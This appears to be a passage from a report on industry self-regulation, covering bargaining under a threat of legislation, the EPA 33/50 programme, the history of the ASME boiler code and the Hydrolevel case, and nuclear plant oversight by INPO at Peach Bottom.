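| 0.1 | 5 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 63 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 89 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of a law can lead an industry to promise 32 units, because the first 32 cost it only 5, while the last 32 the law requires would cost about 27. If every unit cost the same, the industry would promise no more than the average number it expected to have to deliver if it waited, and the public would gain nothing from the deal. A weak threat therefore works best on an industry that still has cheap improvements to make.

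The third column shows ceilings, and actual deals may fall well below them. At t = 0.4, a regulator who cares only about pollution should refuse any reduction under 40, but one who also counts the firms' costs might settle for less. If each unit of reduction is worth 1 to the public, the law would bring a net gain of 100 − 50 = 50, so a 0.4 chance of it is worth 20. A voluntary reduction of only 23 would also bring a net gain of about 20. The bargain could therefore land anywhere from 23 to 63, depending on who negotiates better. Segerson and Miceli asked in their subtitle whether such agreements are good or bad news for environmental protection, and here they could be either, because the deal could reduce pollution by less or more than the 40 expected from the threat of law.

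In an earlier companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) showed that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The two sides generally agree on a larger reduction when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the reduction can reach the level that is best for society, though the model does not guarantee this.

### Putting numbers on the threat

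The estimate should include how strict the law would be as well as how likely it is, because firms care about both. In the example, firms would promise a reduction of at most 45 when facing an 80 percent chance of a law that requires 50, but up to 50 when facing a 25 percent chance of a law that requires 100. A bill that looks sure to pass may therefore be a weak threat if the industry expects to weaken it in committee. If lobbyists could cut the requirement from 100 to 60, the ceiling at t = 0.4 would drop from 63 to 38.

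Cheaper methods, by contrast, increase the reduction an industry will accept. If the industry's own methods cost 20 percent less than the law's, it will accept about 71 at t = 0.4 and 100, as much as the law would require, at t = 0.8. These savings are the best argument for a voluntary deal over a statute, and the argument is stronger for industries in which plants differ so much that a uniform rule would waste a lot of money.

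Firms know their costs better than officials do and have a reason to exaggerate them. If they exaggerate all costs by the same factor, the ceiling does not change, because doubling both C(v) and C(m) does not affect the inequality. Officials should worry more when an industry says its own proposal would be ruinously expensive but says little about the cost of the law.

An analyst can also use an industry's offer to estimate how likely the industry thinks a law is. If a reduction of 20 would cost the industry 2 and the law would cost it 50, offering that reduction makes sense if it puts the chance of the law at about 4 percent. The offer may just be an opening bid, but if the industry sticks to it after months of talks, it probably does not believe the minister's threat to legislate.

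### One firm's temptation to leave

Segerson and Miceli's 1997 paper also found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when several firms are involved. Suppose ten equal firms each pay 2 toward the 63-unit deal to avoid a law that would cost each of them 5. A firm that quits saves 2, so it would lose by quitting only if its departure raised the chance of the law by more than 40 percentage points, and few firms have that much influence on a legislature. The other nine might still carry out the deal, but each of them has the same incentive to quit.

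The temptation is this strong because the law would apply to all ten firms equally, whichever of them caused it. A threat that applies only to firms outside the agreement is much harder to escape. For example, if firms that stayed out were certain to face a cost of 3, each of the ten would pay its 2 and stay in. Governments can create such a cost by inspecting non-members more often, though this gives members a reason to value membership more than the conduct it is meant to represent.

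### Why the industry would keep its word

The bargain in the model gets the industry to sign. Legislators then have less reason to pass the bill they were considering, and some will drop it. If the industry then sees no chance of a law, it could save 20 by breaking its promise and would face no penalty. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, starts from the same difficulty, which is that the regulator has no legal tool to enforce an agreement that pre-empts a law.

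The same inequality can also be used to predict how much of its promise the industry will keep. Let s be the chance that breaking the promise would revive the law. If s stays at 0.4, the industry does best by delivering the whole 63. If s falls to 0.1, it will deliver about 32 and quietly drop the rest, and if s falls to zero it will deliver nothing. The public would then have done better without a deal, since refusing to negotiate would have produced an average reduction of 40.

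Segerson and Wu (2006) proposed a remedy for water pollution that officials cannot trace to individual farms. The regulator sets a pollution target, rather than negotiating one, and invites polluters to meet it voluntarily. If they miss it, they all pay a tax based on the measured pollution. Because the tax is already law when the farmers sign up, officials don't have to persuade a legislature to act after a failure. But the design requires measuring the result, which is possible for pollution in a river but not for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion. For a hazard like that, an observable event, such as a failed inspection or a missed deadline, would have to trigger the fallback rules.

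### Heading off a campaign

The threat can come from citizens as well as from a regulator negotiating with firms. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled firms that try to keep citizens from demanding a law. Organising takes time and money, so citizens campaign only if they would gain enough from a law to justify the effort and expense. Firms act first, and can clean up just enough that the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies a campaign.

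In a simplified version with the same numbers as before, the law would require a reduction of 100, each unit is worth 1 to the public, and a successful campaign costs the citizens 30. If firms do nothing, citizens gain 100 − 30 = 70 by campaigning, so they campaign. If firms cut pollution by 70 on their own, a campaign would gain citizens only the remaining 30, which equals its cost, so they don't campaign. The firms spend 24.5 instead of 50.

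Firms must do more when citizens can organise more easily. If a campaign costs 10, firms must cut by 90, but if it costs 100 or more, there is no threat and they need not do anything. This gives industry a reason to clean up, but also a reason to make campaigning harder, for instance by keeping information from neighbours.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which voluntary action of this kind leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Citizens could still have campaigned and chose not to, so they must do at least as well as they would have by campaigning. Firms would not have acted early unless it saved them money. Both sides also avoid the expense of a political fight.

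The argument is sound if the people who decide whether to campaign are the same people who bear the harm. Suppose instead that only half of those affected would organise, and that they would pay the whole 30. They would get 50, half of the law's benefit, and have 20 left after paying for the campaign. Firms can prevent the campaign with a reduction of 40, which costs the firms 8 and gives the organisers the same 20. The public as a whole then gets 40, where the law would have given it 70 after campaign costs, and the neighbours who would not have organised lose the most.

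Citizens also have to know how much a firm has reduced its risks. Americans can see smoke and look up a plant's reported toxic emissions, but they cannot see whether a relief valve works. A firm facing a campaign over accident risk can spend its money on plant tours and a new fire engine, and citizens may accept a much smaller reduction in risk than they think they have won. The public can also lose when a firm's early action weakens a law instead of preventing it, because legislators may write the industry's existing practice into the statute.

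To test their theory, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett compared toxic emissions across US states, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their toxic releases more in states where membership was higher. However, the data were totals for whole states, and states with many conservationists differ from the others in their industries and politics.

Innes and Sam looked for the same pattern in individual companies, using membership per head of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, in the states where each company had plants. A 10 percent larger membership went with about 3 percent lower releases, though the result was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Larger membership also went with more enforcement actions under existing law. Part of what looks like fear of a new law may therefore be fear that neighbours will report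 breaches of existing law.

### The 33/50 programme

Innes and Sam mainly studied the 33/50 programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency started in 1991 as its first formal attempt to get firms to cut pollution voluntarily. The agency aimed to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from their 1988 level by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It first wrote to the 509 largest emitters, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the releases. It eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined.

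Firms that joined had to file a plan, and more than 82 percent gave specific targets, but the agency could not enforce them. It offered some technical help and insisted that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that participants would get no relief from ordinary inspections and other firms would get no extra attention.

Between 1990 and 1996 participants' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3 percent, and other firms' releases fell by 42.9 percent. These totals are weak evidence of the programme's effect, because firms chose whether to join, as they did with Responsible Care, and because an international treaty was also phasing out two of the chemicals. Critics added that the 1988 baseline let firms claim credit for cuts made before the programme began. In Innes and Sam's sample, future participants cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990 and non-participants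 by 35.5 percent, which does not support the suspicion that firms joined because they were already close to the goal.

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing companies with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated which firms would join, then used that estimate to correct for self-selection. The correction was statistically significant.

Firms that had already been in trouble with regulators were more likely to join. Roughly half of the firms in the sample joined, and a recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. More inspections and responsibility for more toxic waste sites had similar effects. Selling directly to consumers made no significant difference, which is not surprising because consumers were unlikely to know which firms had joined. Innes and Sam remark that even a researcher had to make an effort to find out.

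By 1995 participants seem to have benefited from joining, regardless of what the agency said. Innes and Sam estimate that taking part reduced a plant's inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. They call this an implicit reward and argue that the prospect of it encouraged firms to join.

They also estimate that participation cut releases by more than 45 percent of participants' average 1990 level. Between 70 and 85 percent of that effect came in 1992, the first full year, and the changes in 1993, 1994 and 1995 were too small to be statistically significant. The drop in inspections began in 1993.

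Innes and Sam see this as a good bargain because the state gets less pollution and saves on inspectors. Alternatively, firms may have made quick, easy cuts to earn the reward, then stopped once the inspectors eased off. The timing fits either explanation. The study covered releases of the 17 chemicals and inspections under the clean air law, so it cannot show whether participants grew careless about other hazards when fewer inspectors came.

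Researchers disagree about the size of the pollution effect. Innes and Sam report that Khanna and Damon had earlier estimated it at below 19 percent, and that Vidovic and Khanna later argued that it disappears once the analysis allows for trends over time. Innes and Sam allowed for such trends and still found a large effect across a wider range of manufacturers. Because estimates for this one programme range from zero to 45 percent, it would be unwise to count on more than a modest, early and probably one-off improvement from the next.

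### Which plants followed through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a question the bargaining models leave out: whether, and under what conditions, plants' legal compliance improves after they commit to self-regulation. Their sample consisted of US industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to self-regulation under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduced penalties for firms that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

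Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and when regulators also watched their competitors. The effect of watching competitors makes sense in an industry where careful firms worry that careless ones will undercut them.

Plants that committed themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions were more likely to keep their promises than plants that did so under one. Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can strengthen or weaken a firm's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager who chooses to audit the plant may come to see auditing as part of the job, while one who signs after a warning letter may see signing as a way to get rid of the regulator. A simpler explanation is that regulators threaten the firms they trust least, and those firms would have been slow to follow through anyway.

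Short and Toffel found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Innes and Sam found that firms with a history of enforcement actions were especially keen to join the 33/50 programme, and that joining brought fewer inspections. If Short and Toffel's results carry over, 33/50 drew in some of the firms least likely to keep a promise and then relaxed the surveillance that might have held them to it. The two studies covered different programmes, so this is an inference, but the designer of a similar programme could easily guard against the problem by making any cut in inspections depend on a clean record after joining.

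Short and Toffel's result on threats can be reconciled with the bargaining model, in which a stronger threat always gets a larger promise, because the model concerns how much an industry will agree to and Short and Toffel measured what plants did after agreeing. A general expectation that the state will legislate if the industry fails is also different from an ultimatum to a particular plant. The evidence favours close, routine inspection of every firm, while legislation remains possible, over a warning letter followed by a long period without contact.

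Segerson's (2018) literature review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. She adds that threats raise problems that do not arise when firms act to earn a subsidy or please customers. One difference is that firms know a government hopes never to carry out its threat, whereas it has to pay any subsidy it offers.

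### How a threat fails

| What goes wrong | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|
| Firms do not believe the threat | They offer only what they had already planned, and repeated warnings do not improve the offer |
| The threat fades after the pledge | Firms make most of their cuts in the first year, and then both progress and inspections tail off |
| A weak pledge uses up the threat | Legislators cite the pledge as their reason for dropping a bill that would have required much more |
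| Firms resent the threat | They file every form on time, but little changes in the plant |

Disbelief is the easiest problem to spot before anyone signs, because one can work out from the industry's offer how likely a law would have to be to justify it. Firms watch what legislators do with a bill more closely than what they say about it. When a proposal visibly stalls, as the plan for a US federal AI regulator did in 2026, firms are likely to lower their estimate of t. A government can counter disbelief by doing some of the legislating in advance. A drafted rule with a date on it takes little effort to finish, and the industry's lawyers can calculate what it would cost to obey.

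Fading is harder to catch because the early results look good. An evaluation of the 33/50 programme at the end of 1992 would have found most of the benefit that Innes and Sam credit to the whole period, and a minister could reasonably have expected similar gains to continue. Evaluators should therefore look at figures for at least a scheme's third and fourth years, and ask whether the state can still act on them. Escalating penalties are one way to keep that ability, since officials can respond to a small lapse without reviving an entire law.

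A weak pledge can leave the public worse off even when firms keep it, because it can reduce the threat of a law. At t = 0.4, an industry that promises and delivers a reduction of 25 gives the public less than the 40 it could expect without the pledge. The industry may be able to weaken the threat without a formal deal. Suppose it cuts pollution by 20 on its own, at a cost of only 2, and enough legislators decide the problem is in hand that the chance of a law falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the regulator then asks for an agreement, the most the industry will accept, counting the cut it has already made, is about 37 instead of 63. This ceiling is a little above the 32 in the table because the industry has already spent the 2 and cannot get it back by refusing. A pledge should therefore be compared with what the legislature would probably have done without it, since almost any pledge will look like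 progress when compared with what firms were doing the year before.

A firm that resents a threat of law and one that doesn't believe it can look alike from outside, since both produce paperwork and little else. A sterner threat may convince the firm that doubts it but make the resentful one more resentful. The date the firm signed may help to tell them apart. If it signed within weeks of a warning letter addressed to it by name, it probably believed the threat. In that case, inspecting the firm and its competitors more often is more likely to work than sending another letter.

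## Writing the rules and settling who must follow them

Once an industry has a reason to regulate itself, someone has to write the rules and decide who must follow them. A badly written code can leave every firm's behavior unchanged, and a strict code can mainly harm a competitor with a new product.

### Three kinds of rule

A rule can require a technology (means-based regulation), a result (performance regulation) or a management process. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) match these to stages of a firm's work. Technology requirements apply to what the firm does, performance requirements to its output, and management requirements to its planning.

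Some rules require a specific technology. A boiler can overheat or even explode if its water drops too far, so the American boiler code requires every heating boiler to have a device that automatically cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. An inspector can see whether the device is there. But the rule gives engineers less reason to look for something better, and people may dispute whether a new design complies.

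Coglianese's *NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* gives the example of a rule that requires a building to be cleared within a set time. The owner can choose among wider stairs, better alarms and more drills to achieve that result, and anyone can test it by timing an evacuation.

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture changed its rules to require meat and poultry plants to plan their own controls on hazards. Its inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal most microbes. Each plant must now chart its production, list the hazards at every stage, and identify the points, such as cooking, where it can remove or reduce them. The plant chooses its own equipment and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature. It must then check on a schedule that the limits are met, correct any lapse and keep records. The plan needs no approval in advance, but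 the plant breaks the rules if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

Result rules work badly for a risk that nobody can yet measure, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion, and a plant with a tenth of that risk has about a 99 percent chance. A technology rule also works badly if its writer does not know which device would prevent the accident. A process rule at least makes the people who know the plant look for its dangers. Coglianese and Lazer find this approach most useful where firms differ from one another and their results are hard to monitor. OSHA chose it for chemical accidents in 1992, when it required firms holding more than a set quantity of certain chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and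 make sure staff followed them.

The public loses a definite standard of safety. An inspector can establish that a hazard analysis exists, and a skilled one can judge whether it is competent, but the firm still decides how much risk to accept. Small firms may lack the staff to do the analysis, and a cynical firm can write a plan it doesn't intend to follow. Under Responsible Care, certified management systems had no discernible effect on emissions. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main means of environmental protection.

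According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, regulators often combine regulatory designs. A sensible combination would require firms to follow a process for finding unfamiliar hazards and set a fixed requirement for each hazard that engineers already understand. As engineers learn more, the rule-writer can replace parts of the process with definite limits.

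### How an engineers' code became state law

Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Boilers were also being run at higher pressures. The typical pressure for a boiler driving machinery rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

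Private boiler standards came before state rules. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company developed standards in 1888, and that the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them the following year. The insurer had an interest in sound boilers, but neither body could force the standards on a factory owner who went uninsured and bought a cheap boiler.

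On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the wooden building collapsed and burned. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 150. According to the National Board, the organisation of American and Canadian boiler inspectors, the boiler dated from 1890, and the chief engineer distrusted it and used it only reluctantly. After another shoe factory explosion at Lynn in 1906, the governor of Massachusetts demanded action in his inaugural address, and the state passed a boiler law and set up a Board of Boiler Rules. The early rules were short. One limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch. Ohio passed its own law in 1911, a year after an explosion at a tin-plate works in Canton that, according to Farm Collector, killed at least fifteen people.

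Differing state laws were a nuisance to manufacturers. Brennan quotes the chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Brennan lists seven other members: two boiler manufacturers, two professors, an insurance engineer, a steel producer and a mechanical engineer. The boiler makers therefore had expertise on the committee but were far short of a majority.

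Some manufacturers still objected to limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. One Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition of the code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages. ASME had no power to impose the code, so it became binding only as states and cities wrote it into their laws. In 1919 state boiler officials formed the National Board to enforce it uniformly, under the slogan "one code, one inspector, one stamp". A manufacturer could then build to one set of rules and sell across state lines.

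South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005, after 20 bills in 30 years. The boiler industry had lobbied for a law, and businesses that used the equipment had opposed it. The bill that passed left out pressure vessels, such as tanks of compressed gas, because their owners objected most. Under the statute, a new installation that conforms to "the most recent edition" of the ASME code meets the state's engineering standard. This wording keeps the law up to date, but it also lets a private committee change what satisfies the law without a vote by any legislator. The state kept the power to shut down a dangerous boiler and to fine its owner up to $5,000 for each violation.

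Boilers became much safer over the century. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* counts 127 deaths from boiler and pressure-vessel accidents over ten years ending in the early 2000s, or just under 13 a year, compared with 259 in 1880. Deaths fell even though there were far more boilers. The United States had about 100,000 in service in 1890, and manufacturers registered 153,400 new ones with the National Board in its 2005 fiscal year alone.

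The code probably deserves much of the credit, but these figures cannot show how much. Materials and equipment improved too, and Brennan's chronology dates welded drums, X-ray examination of welds and reliable flame controls to the 1930s. South Carolina would have been a useful comparison, but without a law, nobody there had to report accidents. Human error, which construction rules do little to prevent, was still the leading cause of accidents at the end of the century. A code for new boilers would not have replaced the old boiler at Brockton, which is why the state laws also covered the inspection of boilers already in use.

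### Tests for a usable rule

A rule should be written so that an outsider can tell whether a firm has broken it. An inspector can check a pressure limit with a gauge, but many trade-association codes do not meet this standard. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* compared American environmental management codes by how ambitious their aims were and how reliably their wording would lead to action. The textile manufacturers' code required members only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, so describing a meeting could be enough to comply. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. The chemical manufacturers' code was vaguer, requiring distribution measures "appropriate to the risk level".

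A rule should also require more than the law or current practice. Some of the codes in Nash's comparison included a promise to obey environmental regulations, which members had to do anyway. A rule that merely describes what firms already do is harder to spot. Nash cites a study of 16 mid-sized chemical firms in 1995, some of which said that Responsible Care had changed little beyond documenting existing practices. Before adopting a draft, an association can ask each member what it would have to change and what that would cost. If no member would have to change anything, the draft only describes current practice. The boiler makers' complaints about pressure limits were at least a sign that the limits would affect them.

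Finally, a rule needs a procedure for changing it and a public record of the changes. The boiler code had grown to more than 16,000 pages by 2001, and ASME relies on over 800 volunteers to maintain it. They also issue "code cases", which permit new materials and methods that the existing rules do not cover. Without a public record, an industry could relax its code once a scandal had faded, and neighbours or buyers who relied on the old version would not find out. The record should include official interpretations, because answering a question about a rule can change its effect as much as amending it.

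### Who must follow the rules

Only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes when Nash surveyed them in 1999. A demanding code gives members a reason to leave, and how much this matters depends on the terms of membership.

| Terms of membership | Effect on free riders | Effect on newcomers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: members may ignore the code | They stay out at no cost | They can trade without adopting it | Textile manufacturers' code |
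| Conditional: members must accept the code | They lose the association's services but still share the industry's good name | They can trade outside the association | Responsible Care |
| Compulsory: the law binds every firm | They cannot leave, though they may cut corners | They must meet rules that established firms may have written | State boiler laws; membership rules for US securities brokers |

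About a third of the textile association's members took part in its open code. These members tended to supply clothing companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which already had their own codes of conduct. An open code can help buyers find good suppliers, but it puts little pressure on a firm whose customers do not care.

Conditional membership puts pressure on firms only when they value belonging. In the ten-firm example, the threat of expulsion would deter a firm only if membership was worth more than the 7 it gained by quitting. Lobbying, one of an association's main services, often benefits non-members, so an expelled firm may still benefit from it. A chemical distributor had more to lose, because its suppliers wanted assurance about its safety practices. The distributors' association was therefore able to end the membership of three companies in 1995, and later of nine more that refused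 an on-site review.

Nash uses the term "lead industry regulation" for arrangements in which large, well-known firms set standards for the companies that do business with them. Ford and General Motors did something similar in 1999 when they told their main suppliers to obtain certificates for environmental management. Nash suggests that codes may be most effective when large firms enforce them on trading partners. The evidence for this is thin, since it shows stronger enforcement but not cleaner or safer plants. This approach also offers no way to restrain the large firms themselves.

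Compulsory membership prevents firms from leaving, and it makes most sense where an accident at one non-member firm could harm many people. A voluntary body cannot force a reluctant newcomer to join, a difficulty the American nuclear operators' institute faces with new reactor firms. But compulsion also creates a risk, familiar from licensed professions, that established firms will use the rules to limit competition. Ogus notes that most professional associations have at some time banned their members from advertising, supposedly for ethical reasons, which made it harder for customers to compare prices.

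South Carolina's boiler law has a safeguard for newcomers. A firm with an unusual design can apply for a special permit, and the state must grant it if the firm shows that the design is as safe as one that follows the regulations. Anyone with an interest may comment, but a state department, not the firm's competitors, makes the decision.

### How a rule can injure a rival

Industry standards are agreements that competitors often help write, and courts treat such agreements with suspicion under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Businesses harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses. Most safety standards raise no legal difficulty, because buyers benefit from knowing that a product is safe. Problems arise when a manufacturer's employees can use a standard to condemn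 a competitor's product.

This happened with the boiler code's rule on low water. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for fuel cutoffs for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay in the mid-1960s. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, an important McDonnell & Miller customer. The Supreme Court described what followed in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982).

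John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford insurance company. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped draft a letter that they thought would get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin as subcommittee chairman, as was their normal practice, and he answered it.

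Hardin did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee, because he treated his reply as an "unofficial communication". But it went out on ASME stationery, signed by a full-time ASME employee who had no part in deciding its content. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that the device failed to meet the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James had become its chairman. The subcommittee voted to confirm the substance of the letter, and customers continued to resist the product. James's part in drafting the inquiry became public only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

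McDonnell & Miller's parent company settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant. The jury found against it, and the trial court awarded more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated. The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five of the six justices in the majority held that a standards body is liable when its agents break antitrust law with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably take them to be acting for it. Under this rule, ASME was liable even if it had not approved the scheme or benefited from it.

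ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had ratified what its agents did. Justice Blackmun answered for the majority that this rule would encourage associations to avoid liability by supervising their committees as little as possible. Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and could not guard against every dishonest reply. He feared that it might stop answering questions, and he thought it unjust that the companies behind the scheme had paid so much less than the association they misused.

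Powell was right that the settlements did little to discourage the firms that stood to gain. But ASME's behaviour counts against his claim that an association cannot protect itself. After the affair it began publishing all written inquiries about its codes along with its answers. The review before publication uncovered some technical mistakes, which ASME corrected in print.

### Procedures and legal protection

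Publishing the reply would have let Hydrolevel see it without waiting for a customer to mention it, but would not have revealed who drafted the question. An association should therefore make inquirers disclose any help from committee members. Nobody whose employer sells a competing product should draft or vote on an answer, and at least two people without such an interest should approve it. "Unofficial" answers should not go out on official paper. Appeals should go to people who had no part in the original decision, which would have kept James from serving as chair when Hydrolevel complained.

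These precautions also strengthen an association's position in court. The Supreme Court noted that the case before it did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations. This left room for honest rule-writers to defend a decision that hurts a manufacturer.

The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 can reduce the remaining antitrust risk for standards bodies. Under it, courts weigh a body's effects on competition case by case instead of condemning its conduct outright. A body that notifies the federal antitrust authorities of its work can also limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages. The Act does not extend this protection to companies whose employees sit on the committees, so a firm that copied McDonnell & Miller would still risk paying triple damages.

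Legislators can also shield a scheme from antitrust law by making its decisions count as the state's own, but a statute that only gives power to the trade may not be enough. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The case concerned North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

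## Checking what members do

A firm can agree to a clear and demanding rule and then ignore it, so every scheme needs somebody to check. This can be the firm's own staff, people from other firms in the industry, insurers or hired auditors. They differ in what they can see and who pays them, and the payer often hopes for a good report.

| Checker | What they can see | Who pays them | Why they might go easy |
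|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | Daily work on every shift | The firm | Their careers depend on the managers they would have to criticise |
| Peers from other firms | What experienced operators notice on a visit, plus records | All members, through dues | They want to protect the industry's name, and their own plant is on the list |
| Insurers | Claims, and any inspection they make a condition of cover | The firm, through premiums | A strict insurer can lose business to a lax one |
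| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract lets them measure | Usually the firm they audit | A harsh report can lose them the client |

### The firm's own staff

Employees see far more than any visitor, but managers decide what gets measured. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official US report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, reviews the safety record of BP, which ran the well, over the previous ten years. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In 2005, during that improvement, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Federal investigators concluded that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, but neglected the prevention of fires and explosions. The injury figures may have been accurate, but they were a poor measure of the risk of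 an explosion.

After Texas City, BP hired an independent expert to report on safety at its US refineries. He found that the company had met nearly all its 2009 targets on schedule. His job did not cover drilling, and in April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 men.

Employees who notice a danger must also feel free to report it. A few weeks before the accident, a survey of rig crews that included the Deepwater Horizon's found that 46 percent thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

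### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, believing that one accident anywhere could ruin them all. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, though no law requires it.

INPO treats its reports as confidential, but one set reached the public record. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the directors of the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter and its attachments to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Austin 1988). These papers show how INPO worked at the time.

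A team of INPO staff and "peer evaluators" from other plants visits the site and compares what it sees with INPO's written performance objectives. One objective is that managers monitor day-to-day work, so evaluators check whether supervisors go and look at repairs. The team then presents its findings to the chief executive at an exit meeting. In 1987 INPO gave Philadelphia Electric about a month to respond to the findings.

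INPO's president also privately gives the chief executive an overall rating of the plant, from 1 to 5. A plant rated 1 is excellent. A plant rated 3 meets the high standards that nuclear power requires but may have a few significant weaknesses. A plant rated 5 falls short of the industry's standard of acceptable performance, and "the margin of nuclear safety is measurably reduced". INPO's procedures allow it to ask a utility to shut down a plant if it finds no adequate safety margin.

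The rating came with a bar chart showing how many American plants were in each category and which one the executive's plant was in. INPO strongly urged him to show it to his board. Even a director with no engineering background could see at a glance if the company's plant was among the worst in the country, but people living near the plant were not told its rating.

Plants with poor ratings get their next full inspection early, and a small team makes a "progress check" in between. INPO also circulates recommendations based on accidents and near misses, and checks whether each plant has acted on them. At Peach Bottom in 1987, its evaluators reopened 25 of these recommendations because the plant's response had been unsatisfactory.

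### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining, and afterwards told the chief executive that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent a special letter afterwards. In April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to complain that operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and that the company had not trained them on similar errors at other plants.

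The regulator, the NRC, also fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for numerous errors by licensed operators, and criticised their complacency. That autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised its rating to 4.

In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and encourage professional conduct, which the operators strongly resented. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In the company's own interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. INPO and the NRC had both warned about attitudes at the plant for more than a year, but neither had discovered the worst of the conduct before people who worked alongside the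 crews reported it.

Managers insisted that the trouble was confined to the plant. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the trouble began at head office. The following month the chief operating officer told Pate that the company's consultants had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. A day later the consultants' president told Pate that the problems originated in the corporate organisation, and that he had made this clear to the top executives weeks before. Pate was careful not to accuse either man of dishonesty, but directors who relied on their managers for the consultants' findings would have been badly misinformed.

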